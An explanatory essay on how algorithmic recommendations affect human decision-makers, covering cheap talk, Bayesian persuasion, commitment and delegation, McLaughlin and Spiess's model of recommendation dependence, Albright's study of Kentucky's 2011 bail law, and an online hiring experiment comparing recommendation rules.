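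$$E[(y-m)^2] = b^2 + E[\operatorname{Var}(m \mid n)],$$

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has seen the recommendation $n$. With three ranges and $b = 0.05$, the loss is $0.0025 + 0.0159 = 0.0184$. If the designer had to tell the truth, the remaining uncertainty would be zero and the loss would be 0.0025, about a seventh as much.

The average decision is 0.55 in both situations because a judge who allows for the slant will, on average, choose the average truth plus $b$, whatever the designer does. Slanting the advice only makes individual decisions follow the truth less closely.

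In any single case, though, a designer whom the judge believed would gain by shading the score. That is why a mere intention to be honest doesn't help and commitment does. Commitment means that the designer chooses the recommendation rule before any case arrives, the judge knows the rule, and the designer can't depart from it. In this example both sides gain, since the judge's own loss falls from 0.0159 to zero. (The formulas let the judge go slightly above 1 for the very best applicants.)

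### The prosecutor's test

Commitment doesn't always lead to honesty. In the standard counterexample, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor gains by committing to a test that is only partly informative. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The court judge wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must by law report its full result.

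Without any investigation, the court judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads her to convict the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags 3 in 7 of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent. The prosecutor could secure that by flagging very slightly fewer innocent people.)

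If the prosecutor could announce any verdict he liked, he would always announce guilt, so the court judge would learn nothing and convict nobody. Commitment raises his convictions from 0 to 60.

The judge follows the test in every case, but it doesn't make her more accurate. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, she rightly acquits 40 people and rightly convicts 30, so she is still right in 70.

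The general solution uses a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the court judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. The payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there upwards. A test splits the judge's starting belief of 0.3 into several possible beliefs, and Bayes' rule requires only that they average 0.3. If the test splits the belief in two, the prosecutor's average payoff is therefore the height, at 0.3, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best line runs from a belief of 0, where the payoff is 0, to a belief of 0.5, where it is 1, and gives an average payoff of 0.6.

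The design depends on knowing the judge's threshold exactly. If she needs a 51 percent chance of guilt, a flag from this test isn't enough and she convicts nobody. If she needs only 40 percent, her preferences are closer to the prosecutor's, and he can flag 45 innocent people along with the 30 guilty and get 75 convictions from a less informative test. Closer preferences can therefore lead to less detailed advice under commitment, whereas they allow more detailed advice under cheap talk.

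### Why honesty pays in one case and not in the other

The court judge's decision is all or nothing. Raising her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 turns an acquittal into a conviction, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0 changes nothing, because she would have acquitted anyway. The prosecutor can therefore gain from some results without losing from the others. A loan officer who makes a graded decision adjusts it in proportion to every change in belief, so the increases and decreases cancel out. The designers' goals also differ, because the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the truth, whereas the designer with squared losses wants the decision to follow the truth but stay slightly below it.

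Even with graded decisions, a designer can prefer to reveal nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who advises a politician, where each one's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal. The politician wants the policy to equal the truth. When the truth moves by 1, the lobbyist's ideal policy moves by $\alpha$. The lobbyist should reveal everything if $\alpha$ is above one half and nothing if it is below. Revealing more makes the policy follow the truth more closely, which is too closely for a lobbyist with a small $\alpha$. A constant gap such as $b$ doesn't affect the answer, so a designer who always wants $b$ less than the judge has an $\alpha$ of 1 and should reveal everything. But suppose a court system wants nearly equal sentences for everyone convicted of the same offence, with an $\alpha$ of 0.2. It would rather show nothing to a court judge who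 wants sentences to follow each defendant's history.

When a decision is yes or no, advice can be useful even if the designer hasn't committed to a rule for giving it, as long as the decision the designer wants depends on the truth. Suppose default risks are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the bank wants to approve applicants up to a risk of 0.2, and the loan officer would approve them only up to 0.15. An officer who sees the exact numbers refuses everyone between 0.15 and 0.2. If the algorithm shows only the word "approve" for everyone up to 0.2, the average risk in that group is 0.1, which is below the officer's limit, so the officer approves them all. The bank has no reason to cheat, because the officer already makes the decision it wants in every case.

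If the officer's limit is 0.08 instead, the officer refuses everyone in a group with an average risk of 0.1. A bank that can bind itself to say "approve" only for applicants with a risk of up to 0.16 lowers the average risk of those it recommends to 0.08, and the officer approves them. The bank would still like to get the applicants between 0.16 and 0.2 approved. If the officer suspected the bank of recommending them too, the officer would stop following its advice, so the bank needs a promise that it can't break.

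### Can a designer bind itself?

An algorithm seems well suited to keeping such a promise, because a rule written in code applies the same way to every case. Kamenica and Gentzkow list human institutions that come close to this kind of commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools set their grading policies in advance, and rating agencies do the same with their procedures for scoring hospitals. Medical researchers have to register a clinical trial before they enroll anyone if they want a major journal to consider it.

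Publishing the code would let a judge, or an expert acting for the judge, check that the program reports its prediction without slanting it. This check works only if the judge knows that the published code is the code the courthouse or bank runs. It would also miss any slant that the designer builds into the prediction itself by choosing the training data or the outcome to predict.

Retraining is a bigger problem, because a promise about this year's model doesn't cover next year's. A designer could be honest in the first year and start steering in the second without breaking that promise. This is the move from round one to round two in the alternating game. To count as commitment, the promise would have to cover how the designer may change the rule as well as the rule itself.

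Audits can work with little information. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) consider an outsider who sees only how often the sender uses each message. Universities, for example, publish grade distributions but not how they decided each grade. The sender can cheat undetected only by swapping cases between messages, since any other change would alter how often each message appears. Lin and Liu call a policy credible if no such swap would benefit the sender, given how the receiver responds.

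Honest scoring passes this test in the example with $b = 0.05$. If true values are evenly spread, honest scores are too. A designer who takes 0.05 off every score leaves the top of the scale empty, and the auditor sees it. To keep the totals right, the designer would have to offset each lowered score by raising others. That increases the designer's loss, because the designer also wants better applicants to get higher decisions. The prosecutor passes too, since he values every conviction equally and gains nothing by exchanging a guilty defendant for an innocent one.

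In Lin and Liu's example of a used-car seller, 30 percent of the cars are good, and buyers will pay only if a car is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller promises to pass all 30 good cars in every 100 and 30 of the bad ones. She gets 2 for any car she sells, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. She can therefore raise her payoff per 100 cars from 120 to 150 by failing all the good cars and passing 60 bad ones, which leaves the number of passed cars unchanged. Buyers foresee this, so no car sells. A department whose software recommends its own staff for jobs elsewhere in the company would face a similar temptation to hold on to its best people.

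Such an audit also works only if the outsider knows the true mix of cases. If the scores drift downwards over a year, the designer may have started to slant them, or weaker applicants may have started to apply, and the totals can't show which.

A judge may also only partly trust the designer. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies an institution that issues its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message its political leader chooses, while the audience can't tell which happened. Suppose the prosecutor's laboratory follows its official procedure with probability $x$ and otherwise flags everyone. The prosecutor can still get 60 convictions as long as $x$ is at least $4/7$, about 57 percent, but the official test has to flag fewer innocent people to make up for the corrupt reports. At $x = 0.8$ it can flag 20 instead of 30, and at $x = 4/7$ it has to be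 perfect. Below $4/7$, a flag is never convincing enough, and convictions drop to 0.

Weak penalties for slanting help little. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2004) adds a second kind of message, in which misreporting is penalized, and finds that the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk as the penalty becomes small.

Withholding results is less damaging than altering them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the sender conceal results doesn't change the outcomes, provided the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender discloses. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that in a widely studied class of settings, a sender who discloses selectively can always match the commitment payoff only if the best test never leaves the receiver with a "non-credible" belief. At a credible belief, the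 sender can't gain by disclosing more.

### Handing over the decision

If the designer can't make a credible promise, the judge can instead let the algorithm decide. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares delegation with cheap talk and finds that the less informed party should delegate the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to that party's uncertainty.

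The same example shows when $b$ is too large. If the algorithm decides, every decision equals $m$, which is $b$ below what the judge wants, so the judge's loss is $b^2$. Under cheap talk, the judge gets the preferred decision on average but has to guess within each range.

| Disagreement $b$ | Most ranges possible | Judge's loss with cheap talk | Judge's loss if the algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
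| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Handing the decision to the algorithm is better for the judge than keeping it until $b^2$ reaches 1/12, at a $b$ of about 0.289. The advice stops carrying information at a smaller $b$, so in this example, whenever the judge could learn anything from cheap talk, the judge would do better to give up the decision. A credible promise of honesty would be better for the judge than either cheap talk or handing over the decision, because it would reduce the judge's loss to zero. The designer would rather have the algorithm decide, which is the automation benchmark and gives the designer a loss of zero.

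The comparison assumes that the two sides talk directly. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* examines a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official garbles the report in a way that makes the junior more willing to share information, and for some degrees of disagreement this arrangement works better than handing over the decision. Random errors can also help. *Noisy talk* finds that in the uniform case with squared losses, a small enough amount of noise in the messages can raise welfare for almost every level of disagreement.

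A judge might hope to combine the benefits of delegation and control by letting the algorithm decide but keeping a right of veto. Dessein finds that a veto typically leaves the less informed party worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Presumably the better-informed party then proposes what will survive the veto, and some of its information is lost again.

This case for stepping aside depends on the assumption that the judge has no information that the algorithm lacks. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, drops that assumption and considers a designer who sees the algorithm's prediction, then either acts on it or leaves the case to a person with further information and different preferences. Leaving the case to the person is strictly better only if the further information could lead the person to decide either way and the designer,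 seeing the same information, would always make the same decision as the person.

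## What if the judge pays a price for contradicting the algorithm?

Advice can create a conflict between the judge and the designer, whereas in the models so far any conflict existed before the advice arrived. A doctor who thinks a patient doesn't need a test may still order it when the software recommends it, because a missed diagnosis is harder to defend after an override. McLaughlin and Spiess call this recommendation dependence. In their model, the judge loses more from an error made against the advice than from the same error made following it.

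### Two extra penalties

The judge and the designer still assign the same costs, $c_I$ to a needless refusal and $c_{II}$ to a harmful approval, but the judge also faces two penalties that the designer doesn't count. The judge incurs $\Delta_I$ by refusing a case that the algorithm recommended approving and that would have gone well, and $\Delta_{II}$ by approving a case that the algorithm recommended refusing and that leads to harm. Neither penalty applies to an override that turns out well or to a mistake made by following the advice.

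Without advice, the judge approves up to a risk of $c_I/(c_I+c_{II})$. With advice, there are two limits:

$$p^{\text{approve}} = \frac{c_I+\Delta_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_I}, \qquad p^{\text{refuse}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_{II}}.$$

Suppose the errors cost 1 and 4, as they did for the bank, and each penalty doubles the cost of its error. The loan officer's limit then rises from 20 to 33 percent after "approve" and falls to 11 percent after "refuse". An officer who has weighed everything, including the recommendation, and puts the risk at 15 percent will still refuse the loan if the recommendation was "refuse", although the bank would want it approved. An officer who puts the risk at 30 percent will approve the loan if the recommendation was "approve", although the bank would want it refused.

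A recommendation therefore gives the judge information, which improves the judge's estimate of the risk, but it also moves the limit that the judge applies to that estimate. If the judge and the designer agree on how serious each of the two errors is, moving the limit can only make the decision worse.

### Where the penalties come from

McLaughlin and Spiess propose two reasons a judge might be reluctant to contradict the algorithm. The first is institutional. Bad outcomes trigger audits, lawsuits and public criticism, which go worse for someone who overrode a recommendation. A doctor accused of malpractice, for example, has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice. People who evaluate court judges are supposed to look at the reasoning and ignore the outcome, but they may know more than the judge did about how the case ended, and that can influence how they see the reasoning.

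These pressures are unequal, because a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer. The institutional account therefore predicts a large $\Delta_{II}$ and a small $\Delta_I$.

The second source is psychological. In prospect theory, people measure outcomes against a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess use the result of following the recommendation as the reference point. The judge counts the difference $\lambda > 1$ times if an override turns out worse than that, and once if it turns out better. This leads to the same decisions as penalties of $\Delta_I=(\lambda-1)c_I$ and $\Delta_{II}=(\lambda-1)c_{II}$, so the loan officer with the doubled costs has a $\lambda$ of 2.

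The two accounts make different predictions about decisions that nobody will review, which loss aversion should affect but fear of an audit shouldn't. Loss aversion also pulls the judge towards both "approve" and "refuse".

### Fewer visible mistakes and more invisible ones

In McLaughlin and Spiess's example with two evenly spread numbers, an approval again leads to harm if the judge's number and the algorithm's add up to 1 or more. Each type of error now counts as a loss of 1, so the expected loss is the share of wrong decisions. The judge alone approves when their number is at most 0.5, and is wrong in 25 percent of cases, as is the algorithm alone.

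The one-word advice again switches from "approve" to "refuse" at 0.5. A judge who faces no penalties approves up to 0.75 after "approve" and up to 0.25 after "refuse", and is wrong in 12.5 percent of cases.

With a penalty of $\Delta_{II}=2$ for harmful approvals against the advice, and $\Delta_I$ still at zero, the judge approves after "refuse" only if the chance of harm is at most $1/(1+1+2)$, or 25 percent. In this example, the judge's number must be at most 0.125. A judge who sees 0.2 and hears "refuse" knows that the case is more likely than not to go well (the chance of harm is 40 percent) but refuses anyway. Only the judge's private information could have led to approval, and the penalty keeps it from affecting this decision. The share of wrong decisions rises to 14.1 percent.

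The penalty also reduces harmful approvals from about 63 to 39 per 1,000 cases, while raising needless refusals from about 63 to 102. Because outcomes are observed only after approvals, a bank or court that counted visible mistakes would conclude that the penalty had improved the judge's decisions.

### Moving the cutoff

The designer can respond by recommending refusal less often. To see how much that helps, suppose a message covers a range of width $w$ on the algorithm's scale. A judge who faces no penalty after that message makes errors in a share $w^2/4$ of all cases. After a "refuse" with $\Delta_{II}=2$, the share is $5w^2/16$. With a cutoff at $m$, the total is

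$$\frac{m^2}{4} + \frac{5(1-m)^2}{16},$$

which is lowest at $m = 5/9$, or about 0.556. The share of wrong decisions is then 13.9 percent. Moving the cutoff has recovered only a ninth of the damage that the penalty caused. (It hardly matters here whether the judge knows about the move. One who still assumes a cutoff of 0.5 would be wrong in 13.7 percent of cases.)

McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that, if the penalty is small and some regularity conditions hold, the designer should less often give whichever recommendation the judge follows too readily. In this example, at least, the adjustment helps only a little, because every case still gets one of the two recommendations and the judge still overreacts to one of them.

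### Advice that does worse than silence

In the uniform example, advice with a cutoff at 0.5 never does worse than no advice, because the judge and the algorithm are equally good on their own. Even if both penalties were unlimited, the judge would obey and the result would be the algorithm's own 25 percent. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some other settings, any recommendation is worse than none.

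For example, suppose half of all cases would go well and half badly. The judge's own impression is right 70 percent of the time, the algorithm is right 55 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If either error counts as a loss of 1 and both penalties are 2, the judge overrides "approve" only when the chance of harm is above 75 percent, and "refuse" only when it is 25 percent or less.

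If the judge's impression is good and the recommendation is "refuse", the chance of harm is 34 percent. That isn't low enough to justify an override, so the judge refuses. Likewise, if the impression is bad and the recommendation is "approve", the judge approves. The judge therefore always follows the algorithm, which is the weaker source, and is wrong in 45 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent without advice. Redesigning the recommendation rule can't fix this. Even when both sources point to harm, its chance is only 74 percent, which isn't high enough to justify overriding "approve", so the judge would still follow every recommendation.

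When a judge defers to the algorithm, how much is lost depends on how good the judge's unused information was. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For judges like these, some extra reluctance to override might do no harm.

### A third message

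In the 45 percent example, the designer should make no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess add this option to the recommendation rule as a neutral message, "no recommendation", which carries no penalty because the judge has nothing to contradict. They cite a sepsis prediction algorithm by Shashikumar and colleagues that can output "I don't know".

In the uniform example with $\Delta_{II}=2$, it is best for the algorithm to recommend approval below 0.357, refusal above 0.714, and nothing in between. The share of wrong decisions drops to 8.9 percent.

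| Advice | Wrong decisions, no penalty | Wrong decisions, $\Delta_{II}=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Two messages, cutoff 0.5 | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Two messages, cutoff 0.556 | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| Three messages, best cutoffs | 8.3% | 8.9% |

Most of this gain comes from the extra information in a third message. Even without a penalty, the judge's error rate falls from 12.5 to 8.3 percent. But the neutral message also reduces the number of cases in which the judge hears "refuse". The penalty adds 1.4 percentage points of error with two messages and the best cutoff, and 0.6 with three messages.

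A neutral message also guarantees that, with the right rule, the judge with advice does at least as well as the better of the judge alone and the algorithm alone. Two messages without a neutral one can't guarantee this. If the judge alone is better, the designer can have the algorithm stay silent in every case. If the algorithm alone is better, it can recommend its own best decision in every case. The judge will then override it only when that looks worthwhile despite the penalty, and any such override also reduces the designer's expected loss.

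All of this depends on silence being neutral. If a hospital's software usually flags dangerous patients, a doctor who sends an unflagged patient home may still have to explain the decision, and the missing flag may even make it easier to explain than before. Silence would then act as a recommendation.

### When the judge sees a full score

Many tools show a score without stating a recommendation. A doctor who sees a high risk score may still read it as "order the test". McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge is then penalized for departing from whatever action the score implies. The designer can't reword a recommendation that the judge infers, but can withhold the score.

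In the second example, the chance of harm is the average of the judge's number and the algorithm's, and each error again carries a loss of 1. The algorithm's score therefore runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and a score above 0.5 implies refusal. A judge without the algorithm has an expected loss of 0.375. A judge who sees every score and faces no penalty for contradicting the algorithm has an expected loss of 0.333. This is the lowest possible loss, and it is above zero because the outcome remains partly random.

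With $\Delta_{II}=2$, the judge refuses everyone with a score above 0.5, however good the rest of the case looks, and the loss is 0.354. If the algorithm instead hides every score between 0.40 and 0.60, the loss falls to about 0.34, which closes roughly two thirds of the gap to the ideal.

Hiding the score helps when it is close to 0.5. A score of 0.51 gives the judge almost no guidance, since on its own it means harm and no harm are about equally likely. Yet it falls on the "refuse" side, so the judge faces the full penalty for an override. Hiding it loses little information and removes all of the distortion the penalty causes. A score of 0.70 is much more informative, so hiding it would do more to worsen the decisions than to improve them. If the judge faced no penalty, hiding any score would make the decisions worse.

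This works only if the judge reads a missing score as a risk of about one half. McLaughlin and Spiess's general result requires that the judge feel no pull in either direction at the risk level where both decisions are equally good by the algorithm's criterion.

Their model also implies that a tool that shows the judge a score should not add an explicit recommendation. The judge already has the information from the score, so the recommendation can only distort the decision.

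### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Kentucky's legislature did the reverse in 2011, when it passed a law adding a recommendation to the risk level that judges could already access for each defendant. The two are usually introduced together, so Albright (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses this sequence in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate their effects.

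Court judges in Kentucky made bail decisions by telephone in a few minutes. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer described the defendant and the alleged offence to a court judge, who decided whether the defendant had to post money to be released. The officer also filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which gave the defendant a score from 0 to 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added the most, at 7 points. The officer told the court judge only whether the score was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above).

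Starting June 8, 2011, House Bill 463 recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. To override the recommendation, a judge had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The algorithm recommended lenient bail in 90 percent of cases, while court judges had been granting it in only 32 percent. To match existing practice, it would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. McLaughlin and Spiess set aside this kind of disagreement between designer and judge for most of their paper and mention it as an extension. When the designer and the judge weigh the costs of the two errors differently, recommendation dependence can work in the designer's favour, because it pulls the judge towards the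 decision the designer wants.

In their model, a mistake is worse for the judge if it goes against the advice. In Albright's, a mistake is also less bad for the judge if it follows the advice, because part of the blame passes to whoever wrote the recommendation. The court judge from earlier regards a harmful release as nine times as bad as a needless detention and so releases only up to a risk of 10 percent. If a recommendation to release shifts enough blame to the legislature to reduce the nine to four, the limit rises to 20 percent.

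If a recommendation matters only as information, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the defendant's risk level. If it changes the consequences a judge faces for mistakes, lenient bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

### The size of the effect

Albright's data cover more than 130,000 first bail decisions made between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, when the checklist didn't change. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright leaves those offences out.

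The broadest comparison is between low-risk and moderate-risk cases and high-risk ones, before and after the law. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases, from 31 percent, which is an increase of roughly half. It showed no similar rise in the high-risk cases. Even after the law, judges set money bail in more than half of the cases where the recommendation was against it.

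A narrower comparison is between defendants with almost the same score, just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. But they also had a milder risk label and fewer prior felony convictions, which had already made lenient bail 6.5 points more likely before the law. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40 percent, since 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail.

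One remaining problem is that the law also made the risk level a mandatory part of the call, so the prediction may have been new to some court judges as well. To estimate how many, Albright looks at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that court judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the estimate to 4.6 points at worst. This leads to the headline result, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient bail in marginal cases.

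That figure has come down over time. Albright (2024) reported 50 percent in a March 2024 draft, and another draft gave 40 percent. In Albright's slides, the difference at the cutoff between scores of 13 and 14 is 7.6 points instead of 6.2. Every version finds an effect, but the data cover less than three months before the law, so the comparison's baseline is noisy. According to Albright's CV, the paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025.

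### Was it really about blame?

The study is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions when the prediction behind it stays the same, but the evidence on why this happens is weaker.

A recommendation might carry information after all. The risk levels only rank defendants, so a judge can't tell from "moderate" how many of them miss court or get arrested again. A judge could reasonably take the new law as a sign that moderate-risk defendants are safer than the label suggests. Albright partly answers this with evidence from misdemeanour defendants who scored zero. They were obviously low-risk, because they had no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, but lenient bail still rose among them by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

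But that result doesn't fit the blame theory very well. Protection from blame is most useful when something is likely to go wrong, and with these defendants it seldom would. A simpler explanation is that the recommendation was in a statute, and court judges tend to do what statutes suggest, particularly if they otherwise have to state a reason. McLaughlin and Spiess consider an extension with this kind of burden, which applies to every override whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. It shifts the judge's limits in much the same way, but a judge who faces it may follow advice that is certain to be wrong. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the jump at each score, because that size also depends on how many court judges were close to changing their minds.

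If the statute was what mattered, the recommendation may not have needed to come from an algorithm. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which found that when officials used a worksheet to calculate the recommended sentence and made a mistake, the actual sentences moved with the error.

Time pressure may also lead judges to follow the recommendation, because accepting it saves thought when they have only a few minutes to decide. An override took only a couple of words, so the paperwork can't have deterred judges much, but deciding that an override was justified took attention. The court records don't show what anyone said on the calls, but comparing busy shifts with quiet ones could test this explanation. Loss aversion also fits the Kentucky results, because it would pull judges towards both lenient and harsh recommendations.

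The direct evidence for blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. A prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and part of the criticism was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. Angelova et al. find that court judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which looks like a response to public scrutiny. The evidence supports little more than Albright's statement, in an interview with McKay (2025) for *Who decides?*, that some of the blame "may go to the legislature".

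The Kentucky evidence also tests only half of the theory, because the recommendation there was lenient. McLaughlin and Spiess worry most about harsh recommendations, since a judge who overrides one risks a visible disaster. Hausman, whom Albright also cites, found that release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so this result can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the predictions.

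### The same recommendation for Black and white defendants

In the 2024 draft, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, even though the recommendation depended only on the score. This widened the gap between them.

The slides give figures for all defendants together. If the recommendations had taken effect automatically, with money bail for everyone at high risk, 91.5 percent of Black defendants and 94.8 percent of white defendants would have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 points. The actual shares after the law were 36.7 and 46 percent, a gap of 9.3 points. Some of that gap existed before the law, so the comparison between defendants with identical scores is better evidence about the recommendation itself.

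The difference came mainly from which court judge heard the case. Court judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, a gap of about a quarter of the average effect. The pattern remained when Albright accounted for the judges' race, sex and experience, how contested their elections were, and local crime rates. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives less political cover in more racially mixed places. That would fit the blame theory, but it is an inference from a correlation across court judges, and the 2025 version of the paper no longer includes the analysis by race.

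## What should be recommended when the judge knows things the algorithm does not?

Suppose half of a judge's cases are familiar to her and half are unfamiliar. Working alone, she is right in 95 percent of the familiar cases and 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones, or 77.5 percent overall. The algorithm is right in 80 percent of both, and she follows any advice she gets. If it advises her in every case, she is right 80 percent of the time. If it advises her only in unfamiliar cases, she is right 87.5 percent of the time, the average of 95 and 80.

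A designer who compared only the overall averages would see that the algorithm beats the judge and advise her in every case. This would lose 7.5 points if she always followed the advice. If she followed it only in unfamiliar cases, she would still reach 87.5 percent. To choose a recommendation, the designer therefore needs to know what the judge would do with and without it.

### What a recommendation changes

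In the November 2026 version of their paper on complementarity, McLaughlin and Spiess describe each case by three potential decisions: what the judge would decide after a recommendation of "yes", after a recommendation of "no", and with no recommendation. Only one of the three happens. The idea comes from causal inference, where a patient has one potential outcome with a drug and another without it.

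Three yes-or-no decisions can combine in eight ways, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four response types.

| Response type | After "no" | No recommendation | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | no | no | no |
| | yes | yes | yes |
| Comply | no | no or yes | yes |
| Defy | yes | no or yes | no |
| Change | yes | no | yes |
| | no | yes | no |

A type describes how a judge responds to one case, so the same manager can ignore the advice on one applicant and follow it on the next.

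McLaughlin and Spiess then assume monotonicity, which means that a recommendation can move the decision only towards the recommended action. This rules out "defy" and "change". The judge's response to a case then depends only on what she would decide without a recommendation (her active decision) and whether she complies. The assumption is reasonable for a sensible rule, but a designer could break it. If an algorithm gave recommendations only for bad candidates, a manager would have reason to reject anyone who came with a recommendation, even if it was "hire".

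The value of a recommendation rule splits into two parts. Let $Y(d)$ be the result of decision $d$, and $D$ the judge's actual decision. Let $T$ be the recommended action where there is one, and the judge's old unassisted decision where there isn't. Then

$$E[Y(D)] = E[Y(T)] + E[Y(D) - Y(T)].$$

The first term is the value of carrying out the recommendations automatically. The second is the gain or loss from the judge's deviations, including any change in how she decides cases where the algorithm gives no advice. Designers usually maximize only the first, which they can estimate from past cases if they know the outcomes. The second depends on how people would respond to a rule that nobody has tried.

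Suppose an algorithm cannot distinguish between 100 job applicants, 80 of whom would do well. If making a bad hire is as bad as missing a good one, the algorithm's best decision is to hire them all. The manager has met them and would hire 70, of whom 68 would do well. A "hire" recommendation can change only his decisions about the other 30. If he followed it for all 30, the firm would gain 12 good employees and 18 bad ones. If he followed it only for the ten he was least sure about rejecting, and seven of them would do well, it would help.

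Economists use instrumental variables for this kind of problem. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to a drug at random, but some patients don't take it. If the assignment affects health only through what the patients take, it is an instrumental variable, and researchers can use it to estimate the drug's effect on those whose behaviour it changed. A recommendation can play the same role if it affects the outcome only through the decision. That condition fails if a doctor who is advised to order a test also examines the patient more carefully. The response to a recommendation may also depend on the whole rule, since a manager who is advised to hire everyone will probably stop listening.

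### A hiring game

McLaughlin and Spiess tested four recommendation rules in an online game. Each participant made 25 decisions about imaginary applicants, who were either good or bad. The participant saw the role an applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications), while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Participants could consult a chart of the whole applicant pool and a list of the recommendations for each personality type. They got no feedback during the game. They received $2.04, plus $2 if one randomly chosen decision was right.

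All the engineers were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. The reported percentages fit a pool with two engineers, two sales applicants and one communications applicant of each personality type:

| Type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | Predictive | Complementary | Triage | Complementary Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
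| A | good | bad | bad | don't hire | don't hire | don't hire | don't hire |
| B, C | good | good | bad | hire | hire | none | none |
| D | good | good | good | hire | hire | hire | hire |
| E | good | bad | good | hire | don't hire | hire | don't hire |

The Predictive rule recommends what the algorithm would do by itself, so it is the automation benchmark. The Complementary rule leaves engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants will hire them anyway. This changes the advice only for type E, where three of the five applicants are good but two of those three are engineers. Triage gives no recommendation for types B and C, because anyone who knows the role can decide those cases correctly. Complementary Triage combines the last two rules.

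Of the 1,675 people who began the survey, 1,083 passed the comprehension questions and finished. About 240 saw each rule and about 120 had no advice. The table compares their results with two scores calculated from the pool. One is the score from following the advice exactly, with ordinary unassisted decisions where there was no advice. The other is the score of a perfectly rational participant.

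| Rule | Advice followed to the letter | Participants | Rational participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 69.5% | 76% |
| Predictive | 76% | 76.2% | 84% |
| Triage | 75% | 78.8% | 92% |
| Complementary Triage | 71% | 80.1% | 96% |
| Complementary | 72% | 81.6% | 92% |

The Complementary rule is worse than the Predictive rule at making decisions automatically, but it was 5.4 points better as advice. It wrongly recommends "don't hire" for type E engineers, but participants knew that every engineer was good and usually overrode it. Accepting this error made "hire" more reliable for sales applicants. Every sales applicant who got that recommendation was good, compared with three in four under the Predictive rule. Participants went against the Complementary advice more often, in 25.6 percent of decisions compared with 19.7 percent, so a designer who aimed for high adherence would have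 chosen the Predictive rule, even though it was worse as advice.

The winning algorithm gave a recommendation for every applicant, and the participants were selective. *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind* (McDowell, 2025) mistakenly describes the algorithm's recommendations as selective.

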